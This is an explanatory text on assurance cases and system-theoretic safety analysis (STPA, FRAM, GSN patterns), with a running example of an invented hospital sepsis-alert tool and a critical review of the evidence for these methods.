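Good evidence about every property can still leave the properties in conflict. Suppose the hospital passes its safety test, with 163 of 200 sepsis patients treated in time. Thirty of the 200 were recovering from surgery, and only 15 of those received timely treatment. The committee could lower the threshold for surgical patients alone, but the extra alerts would slow the nurses' response to everyone else. It expects the following results:

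| Patients treated in time | One threshold for all | Lower threshold after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All others | 148 of 170 (87%) | 136 of 170 (80%) |
| Total | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 157 of 200 (78.5%) |

The lower threshold is fairer to surgical patients, but six fewer people would receive treatment in time. The total would also fall below the pass mark of 161, though it would still be above 75%. Security and autonomy create conflicts too. A phone that locks after a minute protects patients' records but delays the nurse, and a patient who refuses to have their data analysed will get no warning from the tool.

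### One branch for each property

The most direct way to organise such a case is to give each property its own branch. Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, start from the top claim that a system fulfils every quality attribute defined for it. Each attribute has its own module, and "interplay" modules deal with attributes that affect one another. For example, a connected car may need remote software updates to close security holes discovered after its sale, and somebody has to show that the updates cannot make the car unsafe.

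The case study pairs a satellite positioning unit with a hypothetical motorway autopilot. One safety goal is that the autopilot must activate only on certified roads. Meeting it depends on a security goal, which is to protect the unit from anyone feeding it a false position. The argument links the two goals at this level of design and the next, so an engineer who later changes the protection should be able to find the safety claim that relies on it.

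This structure lets specialists in each property work on their own branch, but the number of interplay modules grows quickly. Four properties make six pairs, or eleven combinations if groups of three and four count as well. Warg and Skoglund admit that the interplay arguments can become unwieldy, and they say their patterns capture dependencies but do not cover how to handle trade-offs. The hospital would end up with a safety branch, a fairness branch and a module recording that a lower threshold for surgical patients helps one and harms the other, but the committee would still have to choose without guidance from the structure.

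### A claim about who benefits and who bears the risk

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) moves such conflicts close to the top of the argument. It presents PRAISE, a reusable GSN template whose top claim is that people can use the system for its stated purpose, in its stated context, in an ethically acceptable way. The paper defines a use as ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

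The justice claim directly beneath is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on human autonomy are distributed equitably across all affected stakeholders. Equal shares may not be enough, because an equitable distribution has to take account of existing injustice between groups.

Two strategies, GSN's term for reasoning steps, support the justice claim. One considers benefit, harm and autonomy separately. It draws on three further arguments, which show that the system benefits identified groups, causes no unjustified harm and places no undue constraint on anyone's autonomy. Each argument also yields a table of who gains or bears what. The other strategy uses the three tables together to judge the overall distribution, and it rests on three claims:

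- No group has an ethically unacceptable combination of roles.
- The system does not entrench existing inequalities.
- A multidisciplinary team and the affected stakeholders, or representatives they trust, have agreed on the remaining trade-offs.

The claim about roles sets the strictest test. No group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit must receive compensation. The system also must not unduly constrain the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. In Porter and colleagues' example of an imagined robo-taxi service, the service must not put pedestrians at risk without benefiting them. Human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs must also receive some benefit or meaningful compensation, such as retraining. The designers can try to remove an unacceptable combination of roles by changing the system, its use or its surroundings. If they can't, Porter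 and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

Whether the sepsis tool passes this test depends on how the hospital groups people. If it groups them by outcome, the 9,800 patients who never develop sepsis risk unnecessary antibiotics and gain nothing, so the test would rule out the tool and almost every medical screening programme. On admission, however, nobody knows who will develop sepsis, and every patient gains some chance of an early warning. It seems more reasonable to group people by what the hospital could know beforehand. The test can still rule out some arrangements when people are grouped this way. If the hospital moves a nurse from the children's ward to answer sepsis alerts, the children bear a risk and receive no benefit, because the tool runs only on adult wards.

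The tables are also difficult to fill in, because there are no settled methods for measuring non-physical harms or constraints on autonomy. Porter and colleagues name measurement as the main practical limitation of their approach. They also leave open how far the list of affected people should extend, for example whether it should include miners who extract minerals for computer chips. The robo-taxi service is hypothetical, but Kaas, Porter and colleagues have been building a case for AI voice agents in healthcare (*Ethics in conversation*). PRAISE also supplies the ethical part of the BIG argument.

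### Starting from the goals of the people affected

PRAISE sets its main principles in advance, although Porter and colleagues want stakeholders to help fill in the template and revise it where necessary. Burr and Leslie leave more to the project team, which chooses its ethical goals with help from the people affected, acts on them throughout design, development and use, and then justifies the result. They would prefer templates to come later, from arguments that several finished cases have converged on or from discussion with stakeholders.

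Their running example, an imagined hospital system that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse, resembles the sepsis tool. They write that the claim "This decision support tool is fair" is too vague because it does not specify a notion of fairness. Their improved version specifies the tool, the professionals who use it, the healthcare setting and the goal of health equity, with definitions attached as context. But the claim is still only that using the tool "can help advance" health equity, which would be true if it did so for a handful of patients. The sepsis claim could be stricter and require that the share of surgical patients treated in time be no more than ten percentage points below the share of other patients. The gap is much larger than that with the single threshold, and just within the limit with the lower threshold for surgical patients.

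The triage team also wants its system to be explainable, because patients need to understand a proposed treatment before they can consent to it. Burr and Leslie draw four ways to relate explainability to fairness. Explainability can be a subclaim of fairness, fairness can be a subclaim of explainability, the two can be parallel claims with shared subclaims, or each can have its own assurance case. Burr and Leslie use the first arrangement for illustration and don't argue that it is the right one. The choice matters because, if explainability is only a subclaim of fairness, the team could drop explanations that patients want as soon as it found another way to support the fairness claim.

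In this method, many of the supporting claims concern how the team ran the project, such as the claim that a panel of experts checked the data for diagnostic access bias, which arises when some people have had less access to healthcare and tests than others. *E-LENS* (2025) similarly starts from users' ethical requirements, and treats the argument about an AI model as one part of an argument about the whole system. Teams can build such cases together with an open-source tool, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. *Fair by design* (2024) uses the tool to assess the fairness of AI that supports clinical decisions, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses it for a digital replica of UK airspace.

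Starting from stakeholders' goals makes the result depend on who takes part. If no surgical patients attend the meeting, the case may contain nothing about them. PRAISE offers some protection against such omissions, because its template includes the question of who bears the risk, even if nobody at the meeting raises it. The hospital would probably do best to start with the PRAISE principles and let patients and nurses add to them.

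### Whether an argument can settle a trade-off

The committee still has to choose between its two thresholds, although an argument can sometimes make that unnecessary. The committee could reject an option that left both groups of patients worse off, or that exposed some group to risk for no benefit. It might also find a third option, such as adding a nurse to handle the additional alerts, so that surgical patients gain and nobody loses. Evidence can support or refute each of these arguments.

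If there is no third option, the committee has to weigh six timely treatments against narrowing the gap between the groups from 37 percentage points to ten. The ward's records don't show which matters more. Adding a premise to the case, such as that the gap must never exceed ten points, would justify the lower threshold for surgical patients. But no log or trial supports that premise, and someone who cares most about the total number of patients treated in time will reject it.

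For this step, PRAISE uses reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The participants repeatedly compare their intuitive judgements with ethical principles and practical facts such as cost and law, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, the participants might accept the service if the council agrees to publish air-quality data and to re-evaluate the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.

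Such an agreement is some evidence for the top claim but doesn't establish it. The claim concerns what people could not *reasonably* reject, and people may accept an unfair plan because they are tired, badly informed or outnumbered. Porter and colleagues recognise that the most powerful and wealthy participants could dominate the discussion. They recommend representing the most vulnerable groups adequately and having an independent party, such as an ethicist, present. These safeguards make an agreement better evidence of fairness, though they can't guarantee that the participants will reach one.

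Burr and Leslie also rely on procedure. In their example, a fairness measure supports a claim of fairness because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after deliberation. They add that stakeholders may legitimately challenge the weight given to a goal, so the case must stay open to revision.

An assurance case can therefore narrow the options and describe the effects of each, but for a genuine trade-off it can only record who accepted the choice and why. That record is useful because an assessor can test it by checking whether surgical patients had a representative at the meeting, whether the committee saw the figure of 15 in 30, and who objected.

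Safety claims involve the same kind of judgement, since no evidence proves that treating 75% of patients in time is enough. But industries have norms about which safety risk reductions are reasonably practicable, and Burr and Leslie say it is unclear whether that approach will carry over to ethical claims. Until it does, a hospital that calls its sepsis response trustworthy should include the limit on the gap between groups in its top claim, alongside the 75% threshold, and attach a record of who agreed to that limit.

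## Modelling who controls what

The hospital's top claim covers its whole sepsis response, so whether it is true depends on people who may never meet, including the vendor's engineers, the safety committee and the manager who sets the rota. The hospital needs a model of who can affect a patient's treatment, how they do it and what they know at the time. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) around such models.

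### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under its operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. An engineer using these methods tries to break the chain, for instance by using thicker metal or putting up a barrier.

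An analyst who uses STAMP starts from a constraint, for example that the pressure in a tank must stay below what the metal can bear, and asks who enforces it. The designer might do so by choosing the metal, an inspector by looking for corrosion, a manager by paying for inspections, and a regulator by checking that they take place. If corrosion causes the tank to burst, the explanation includes whatever kept these people from finding it in time.

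Anyone or anything that enforces a constraint is a controller, even without giving orders. Leveson and Thomas include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest. They also explain why some constraints need a controller above the parts. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and manages the total flow, which sometimes means a particular flight can't take its best route. No airline could do this alone, because the distance between two aircraft is not a property of either one.

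### One control loop and how it breaks

The basic unit of such a model is a loop. *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (Powell, Leveson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a doctor and a patient. The doctor is the controller, and the treatment is the control action. Examinations, test results and the patient's account provide feedback. The doctor uses this feedback to update a process model, which is everything the doctor currently believes about the patient, including the diagnosis. When the controller is a computer, the process model is the set of stored values the software uses to calculate its next command.

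Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, sort the ways a loop can go wrong into four classes, according to whether the trouble lies in the controller, the feedback, the path that carries the command, or the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas describe real incidents that fit each class:

- **Controller.** A Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut. The pilots believed they would open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.
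- **Feedback.** Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary.
- **Control path.** In a 2013 incident, an aircraft battery malfunctioned and produced smoke. The system for clearing smoke worked by moving certain valves, but the malfunction had also shut down its power supply, so the valves could not move.
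- **Controlled process.** A navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software's designers had programmed it to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases. It launched a live one.

The same loop on the ward can break in any of the four places. The doctor may attribute a fever to recent surgery, a blood result may go to the wrong ward, a prescription may wait in the pharmacy, or the infection may resist the antibiotic.

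Feedback can also break at the level of management. Powell and colleagues describe an insurer that pays hospitals more if they have few incidents of a certain dangerous kind. Hospital managers pass the incentive on to their staff, who may then report fewer incidents, which improves the insurer's figures without making patients safer.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding hazards and is based on STAMP. Analysts can use it before a system exists, and its four steps are the same whether they are analysing safety, security or privacy.

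**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only part of what produces a loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. A hazard should describe the whole system without naming a faulty component, and a list of more than about seven to ten is probably too detailed. For the invented ward, three might be enough:

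- A patient with sepsis goes more than three hours without antibiotics.
- A patient without sepsis receives antibiotics for it.
- A patient who urgently needs other care waits while staff check for sepsis.

The third hazard is the harm the hospital left out of its top claim. "A nurse ignores an alert" doesn't belong on the list because it is one possible cause of the first hazard, and listing it this early could distract the analysts from other causes. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "every patient with sepsis must receive antibiotics within three hours".

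**Step 2: draw the control structure.** This is normally a diagram with the regulator at the top, the patient at the bottom, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In table form, the ward's might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Orders the hospital or vendor to make changes | Reports of incidents |
| Vendor | Updates the model | Missed cases and false alerts on real wards |
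| Safety committee | Sets the alert threshold | Number of alerts, and time to treatment |
| Ward manager | Sets the rota | How long alerts wait |
| Tool | Raises an alert | Patients' vital signs |
| Nurse | Examines the patient and calls the doctor | The patient's condition |
| Doctor | Starts and stops antibiotics | Test results and the patient's response |

The table shows that the vendor and the committee both control the tool, so a threshold that the committee chose for one version of the model may be wrong for the next. The hospital also has to check whether anyone sends the ward manager the waiting times. If nobody does, the manager can't know when the ward needs another nurse.

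**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways, shown here for one action of the doctor's and one of the committee's:

| How the action is unsafe | Doctor: give antibiotics | Committee: raise the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not start them when the patient has sepsis | Does not raise it when a model update has pushed alerts above 50 per 1,000 patients |
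| Given | Starts them when the patient has only a viral infection | Raises it when many surgical patients with sepsis score just above the old one |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts them four hours after onset | Raises it a week before the new model arrives |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops before the infection has cleared | Does not apply, because this is a single act |

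Every entry names a controller, an action, the way in which the action is unsafe and a context. The context matters most because it determines whether an action such as raising the threshold is safe. The committee can act on the first entry in its column only if it knows that an update has arrived and how many alerts followed.

**Step 4: explain how each one could happen.** A loss scenario explains why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe action would have no effect. Suppose the committee leaves the threshold alone after an update that doubles the alerts. Its members may believe that updates only fix bugs, or nobody may have sent them the new count. Or the committee might vote for a higher threshold, but the IT department might leave the request in its queue for six weeks. The change might also take effect on time but make no difference, because nurses who no longer trust the alerts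 keep skipping them. Each scenario needs a different remedy, and reminding nurses to pay attention would not help with the first three. The hospital can later turn the constraints and scenarios into claims for its assurance case.

### What analysts found in real organisations

Powell and colleagues' study of US laboratory data, sponsored by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers how doctors order medical tests and receive the results. American laboratories analyse more than 12 billion tests a year. Over a year, researchers from MIT and the company Synensys interviewed 50 people, including doctors, laboratory staff, software vendors, insurers, regulators and patients. They identified several hundred unsafe control actions and examined 42 of them further, choosing those that led to the most distinct scenarios. They traced the scenarios to six systemic flaws and made 13 recommendations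 to address them.

Most of the flaws were in the interactions between organisations. Agencies regulated some parts of the system strictly, but few rules covered the exchanges between parts, and it was often unclear who had authority over those exchanges. For example, nobody had adequate means of ensuring that doctors received their patients' results. Laboratories sometimes lacked the clinical details they needed to recognise a result as urgent. None of the people interviewed had a complete view of the system.

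The participants reviewed the scenarios for realism and importance, so the scenarios are credible accounts of how harm could occur, but not of how often it does. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that people in healthcare already knew about the problems. The analysis added a link from each recommendation back to particular unsafe actions and the hazards they could cause.

Thomas and colleagues studied something much closer to the sepsis tool. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals whose software raises alerts according to about 4,000 rules, and three or four people manage all of them. The study found seven systemic factors behind the weaknesses in this arrangement:

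- Feedback about the rules was missing, late or unused.
- Staff fixed broken rules after someone complained and did not look for them beforehand.
- The team was short of people and computing power.
- Nobody appeared to require a hazard analysis of the software before its use.
- Different specialties wanted the same rule to do different things.
- No one owned the rules once they were in operation.
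- Investigators of accidents did not pass their findings to the team that maintained the rules.

Tests of the software would not reveal the missing owner, for example. The health IT team built and repaired the rules, but nobody had the job of checking whether a rule still matched medical guidelines or raised too many false alerts. Many groups assumed that the team was responsible for everything about the rules. The team learned of a broken rule mainly when a clinician chose to report it, and it had detailed logs for only the last 30 days, which made older faults hard to diagnose.

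Even the available feedback was misleading. The recorded override rate was about 90%, but it included purely informational messages whose only button was "OK", and the system counted a click on that button as an override. The rate was therefore not good evidence of severe alert fatigue, and a committee that used it to set a threshold would be working from a false process model.

A command can also suit one group but not another. One rule updated the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever staff recorded a new measurement. Staff on inpatient wards valued this because doctors often forgot to enter a dosing weight. But cancer specialists needed the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. An update after a routine appointment made their treatment plans inaccurate, and someone had to review them by hand.

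An analyst can examine a control structure that exists only in documents. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did this for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a method related to STPA, in which the analyst checks whether every control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents and laws to describe a generic developer. They compared that description with what a complete control structure would need and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

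Four control actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on who and what has access to systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting activity
- reporting incidents

Elsewhere the documents named who enforced a policy but not who wrote it. They also described a controller authorised to expand a model's deployment but none authorised to reduce it. A company may have assigned these jobs without saying so in public, so Carlucci and colleagues do not conclude that nobody does them. The omissions matter most for the risk assessments and summaries, because the law requires them and outsiders should be able to verify that someone is responsible for them.

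### How well the method works

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which STPA's developers took part.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the largest evaluation of the method by regulators. Specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems. They compared it with current approaches, considered recent accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX, and identified its benefits, its limitations and where authorities and industry could use it. Their judgement carries weight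 because they would have to review such analyses. They also had relevant expertise. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (Van Houdt and Thomas, 2025) reports that the FAA's participants included experts in flight testing, human factors and system safety. However, the evaluation was not an independent test, because the specialists had just learned the method from one of its developers.

A 2022 blind comparison by Jamal, Arif and colleagues comes closer to one. It tested STPA against HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry, in which a team considers how each part of a process might deviate from its intended operation. According to a summary published by PSAS, MIT's system safety research partnership, two expert teams analysed the same real system, one with each method. Neither team knew that flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident. The STPA team identified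 dangerous human and automated behaviour that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident.

This is a good design because neither team could have influenced the answer, which came from the incident. With only two teams and one system, however, the better result could be due to the team's skill rather than its method. Thomas was also a co-author. MIT PSAS summarises trials with a similar result, in which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, after seminars and workshops, used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas co-wrote that report too.

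*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each component can fail. Three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart each used every technique once, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance, and wrote a list of safety requirements.

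| Technique | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the first column were statistically significant, but its three shares add up to 100%. Either no two techniques produced the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they did, the column measures how much each technique produced and can't show that STPA found requirements the others missed. Each group also handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists from students with little experience of safety analysis.

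The times conflict with the claim that STPA takes much less effort. STPA took about a third longer than fault tree analysis, and the groups using it needed almost all of their two hours. However, they produced the most requirements per minute.

In 2014, the Finnish research institute VTT compared several methods for nuclear control systems. It reported very positive experience with STPA but wanted more independent evidence. That assessment still seems fair. Reasonable evidence supports using STPA to find dangers that involve software, people and their interactions, but much less supports using it in place of every older method.

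### Different analysts, different structures

Two competent teams could draw different control structures of the same ward. One might show "the hospital" as a single controller that reads the vendor's safety documents and sets the rota. The other might show the clinical safety officer and the ward manager as separate controllers. Only the second team would notice that the officer who reads the documents has no power over the rota.

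Carlucci and colleagues regard such variation as normal for qualitative methods and describe their own results as one defensible application. A written structure lets critics point to specific errors, such as one box that should be two. In the laboratory study, the first model covered only the FDA and the makers of test equipment, and the researchers widened it as each round of interviews brought in more organisations. They would presumably have found fewer flaws with fewer interviews.

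The choice of participants can matter as much as the analyst's skill. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) analysed software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, and which the city describes in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices helped to map the system. Their contributions revealed hazards that the register alone did not, such as citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. No benefit claimants took part, and they might have identified more hazards. For the sepsis response, the hospital could ask two groups, with night nurses and former patients among them, to draw the structure separately, and then investigate every difference between the drawings.

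The analysis cannot be complete, however carefully it is done. Powell and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both warn that their lists of unsafe control actions are not exhaustive. The hospital can show that it considered all four types for each of the seven actions in its structure, which makes 28 combinations. But each combination can occur in any number of contexts, and the combinations don't cover actions missing from the structure. For example, paracetamol can hide a fever from the tool, but the analysis includes this only if somebody thinks of it.

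STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail randomly in the way that probability calculations require. The hospital therefore can't use STPA to show that 75% of patients will receive treatment in time, and must measure the proportion on the ward.

### Gradual drift and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Some systems become dangerous without anyone taking a clearly unsafe action. Suppose nurses on busy nights start entering vital signs at the end of a round instead of at each bedside. Nothing bad happens, so they do it again, and after a few months it is normal practice. Powell and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which each success makes a practice look safer until conditions change.

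An analyst using STPA can include late data in a loss scenario, but must also identify a context in which a particular action becomes unsafe. For drift, there may be no obvious context. Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis, because accidents often follow changes that violate them. This helps only with changes that violate a recorded assumption.

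The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in response to this problem. Carlucci and colleagues say its purpose is to show how danger can emerge gradually from the ordinary variability of work, without any distinct failure of control. The analyst starts with what people do rather than who is in charge. Each activity, or function, has six aspects: input, output, the preconditions for starting it, the resources it uses, the time available, and whatever controls it. The output of one function may be the input or precondition of another. The analyst then asks how each function varies in practice, for example by finishing late or being less precise than usual, and traces how the variations combine.

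On a normal night in the invented hospital, a patient with sepsis receives antibiotics two hours after onset. Sometimes the nurse enters vital signs 30 minutes late or opens the alert 20 minutes later than usual, and sometimes the doctor takes an extra 25 minutes to arrive. The patient is still treated within the three-hour limit if any one or two of these delays occur, but all three together bring the time to three hours and 15 minutes.

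If each of the three delays occurs on one night in ten, all three may coincide on nearly one night in ten, because a busy ward causes them all. Independent delays would coincide on about one night in 1,000. Hollnagel calls this kind of mutual reinforcement "resonance". An investigation of any single step would find only a small delay with a sensible explanation.

Powell, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues decided against FRAM because they regard it as a flow chart of events with no feedback loops, no mental models and no account of how people make decisions. Their criticism is part of a wider disagreement, since Leveson also rejects Safety-II, Hollnagel's general approach to safety. The objection about loops seems overstated, because a FRAM diagram can connect a later function back to an earlier one. The point about mental models is stronger, because a FRAM analysis of the ward could show that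 alerts wait too long on busy nights without showing that the safety committee believes they are answered at once.

The hospital could use both. The control structure would show who can change the threshold, the rota or the model, and whether they receive the information they need. FRAM would be most useful for the work between the first abnormal reading and the first dose of antibiotics, if the analysts watch a few night shifts and don't rely on the written procedure.

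## From control structure to argument

STPA produces lists of hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an assurance case has to show that the hospital has dealt with them. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, offer a reusable pattern for turning the lists into an argument. They draw it in GSN, with claims for each step of STPA, and demonstrate it on a train door controller.

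### The train door argument

The analysis starts with three losses: a passenger falls out of the train, a closing door hits a passenger, or a passenger can't get out in an emergency. Three hazards lead to them. The door may close on someone in the doorway, open while the train is moving or away from a station, or keep passengers inside during an emergency. The table follows one branch of the argument from the top claim down to a single flaw in the software.

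| Claim | Reasoning step | Context | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller poses no unacceptable risk of the listed losses | Show that the design mitigates every hazard | Lists of losses and hazards | Mitigating these hazards deals with the losses they cause |
| The design mitigates the hazard that the door closes on someone in the doorway | Use the control structure to find the unsafe control actions behind the hazard, and show that the design mitigates each one | Control structure and list of unsafe control actions | The control structure provides the knowledge needed to find them |
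| The design mitigates the unsafe control action of giving no "open" command when someone is in the doorway | Go through the scenarios and causal factors | List of scenarios and causal factors | Identifying and elaborating the causal factors mitigates the unsafe control action |
| The design addresses one causal factor, a process model without the rule that the door must open for someone in the doorway | Go through the requirements | List of requirements | Verifying the requirements addresses all the causal factors |

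This branch ends in the requirement that the controller give the "open" command when someone is in the doorway and the door is partly open. The lowest claim is that engineers have implemented this requirement correctly and completely and have verified it. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave that claim unsupported because implementation and verification lie outside STPA. In a real assurance case, test reports would support it.

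Another possible cause of the missing command is a sensor that doesn't reliably detect people in the doorway. This cause leads to two more requirements. The sensor's probability of failure must be below 0.01 per year, and something must continuously monitor whether the sensor is working.

An assessor can start from a test report and find which injury the test helps prevent, or start from an injury and look for the tests. The drawback is the size of the argument. The analysis of this one controller lists 13 unsafe control actions, plus three safe ones that become dangerous if the controller doesn't follow them. These lead to dozens of scenarios and dozens of diagrams.

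### Repairing the pattern

The assumption that identifying causal factors mitigates an unsafe control action is false as it stands. Discovering that a sensor overlooks small children, for example, does not make the sensor detect them. The diagram is sounder than the assumption because the claims underneath are that the design *addresses* each causal factor. An author can replace the assumption with a claim that, once the design addresses these factors, the controller gives the "open" command whenever someone is in the doorway. Tests of the complete door with people, bags and pushchairs in the way would support this claim.

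Verifying a requirement also doesn't show that it was the right one. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) divides the argument about each countermeasure into three claims: the engineers identified the requirements, implemented them and verified the result. Its example is also a train door. In one branch, the train could leave with its doors open if an optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors were all faulty, and the countermeasure is more robust sensors. Eighteen master's students in six groups tried an early version of this pattern, and four of the groups could apply it directly to their own hazard analyses.

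A requirement can pass all three checks and still be too weak. Suppose a rail company runs 1,000 doors, each with a sensor that just meets the limit of 0.01. The company should expect about ten sensor failures a year, and the danger depends on how quickly the monitoring catches them. The argument therefore also needs the claim that a design that meets the requirements reduces the risk enough.

Requirements can also conflict. The rule about opening a partly open door applies whether or not the train is moving. If a door came ajar at speed with a passenger leaning against it, software that met this requirement would open the door fully and cause one of the other hazards. Each branch of the pattern deals with one hazard, so engineers could verify every requirement without noticing the conflict. The argument therefore needs an extra claim that no requirement creates or worsens another hazard.

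Every level also depends on a complete list. Suppose a train stops at a station and a door opens on the side away from the platform. A passenger could fall out, which is one of the three losses. None of the three hazards covers this case, because the train is neither moving nor away from a station. The assumption at the top doesn't cover it either, because it concerns only losses caused by the listed hazards.

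Putting the lists in context boxes makes this weakness harder to see. According to SCSC, authors should use context to explain a claim, and should present anything meant to support the claim's truth as evidence. A hazard list explains what "every hazard" refers to, but the top claim also relies on the list being complete, and that needs support. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani come close to this repair when they suggest that the contexts could become goals to verify later in the system's life. Four extra claims would do it:

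- The hazards cover every way in which the system can contribute to a listed loss.
- The control structure matches the system as people actually build and operate it.
- The analysts considered each control action and each way in which it could be unsafe.
- The causal factors include every plausible reason for each unsafe control action.

Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, build part of this repair into the pattern. They add a layer with one claim per control action, so that a command nobody analysed shows up as a gap. They also pair every assumption with a justification, often an activity such as a peer review of the list. Their software records separately whether the activity would be adequate and whether anyone has carried it out. In their example, a collision-warning system for pilots, 12 assumptions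 had an adequate justification, but only eight of the activities had taken place.

The same software can generate the whole diagram from the results of an STPA. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation may create false confidence. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, the program cannot add it, and the diagram will look just as orderly without it.

### How complete a list can be

Experiments suggest that nobody should rely on one analyst's list. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, compared STPA with two other methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity and reliability (consistency when the same person repeats the analysis).

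McCormack, Read and Hulme report a better result in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace, and STPA found the largest share of the risks in a benchmark analysis, with the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst applied each method, so the ranking may partly reflect the analysts' skill.

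Pooling several people's work seems to help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested a related method by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly more valid. Experts who looked at the participants' "false alarms" thought these might also be credible risks, so the expert analysis may have been incomplete.

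Two teams can also estimate how many unsafe control actions they have both missed, with a calculation biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 unsafe control actions on the ward, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second team has found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If its 35 are also 70% of all the unsafe actions, the total is 50. The teams have found 47 between them, so about three are missing. The estimate is too low if some unsafe actions are hard for everyone to find. If both teams work from a control structure that omits the ward manager, for example, neither will find the manager's unsafe actions.

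*Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis that proposes 15 tests for validating an STPA, found that validation is not common practice among researchers. An organisation can use SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) to show that it has carried out an effective analysis. That is useful evidence about the procedure, but no STPA can guarantee a complete list, so it is better to claim that a specified search found nothing further.

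### The hospital's argument

The train door argument stops at a device. On the ward, most of the controllers are people or organisations, and some of them don't work for the hospital. The hospital and the following argument are both invented. The argument covers one hazard, that nobody assesses a patient with sepsis within an hour of onset. An assessment means a nurse examines the patient for signs of sepsis and calls a doctor if there are any.

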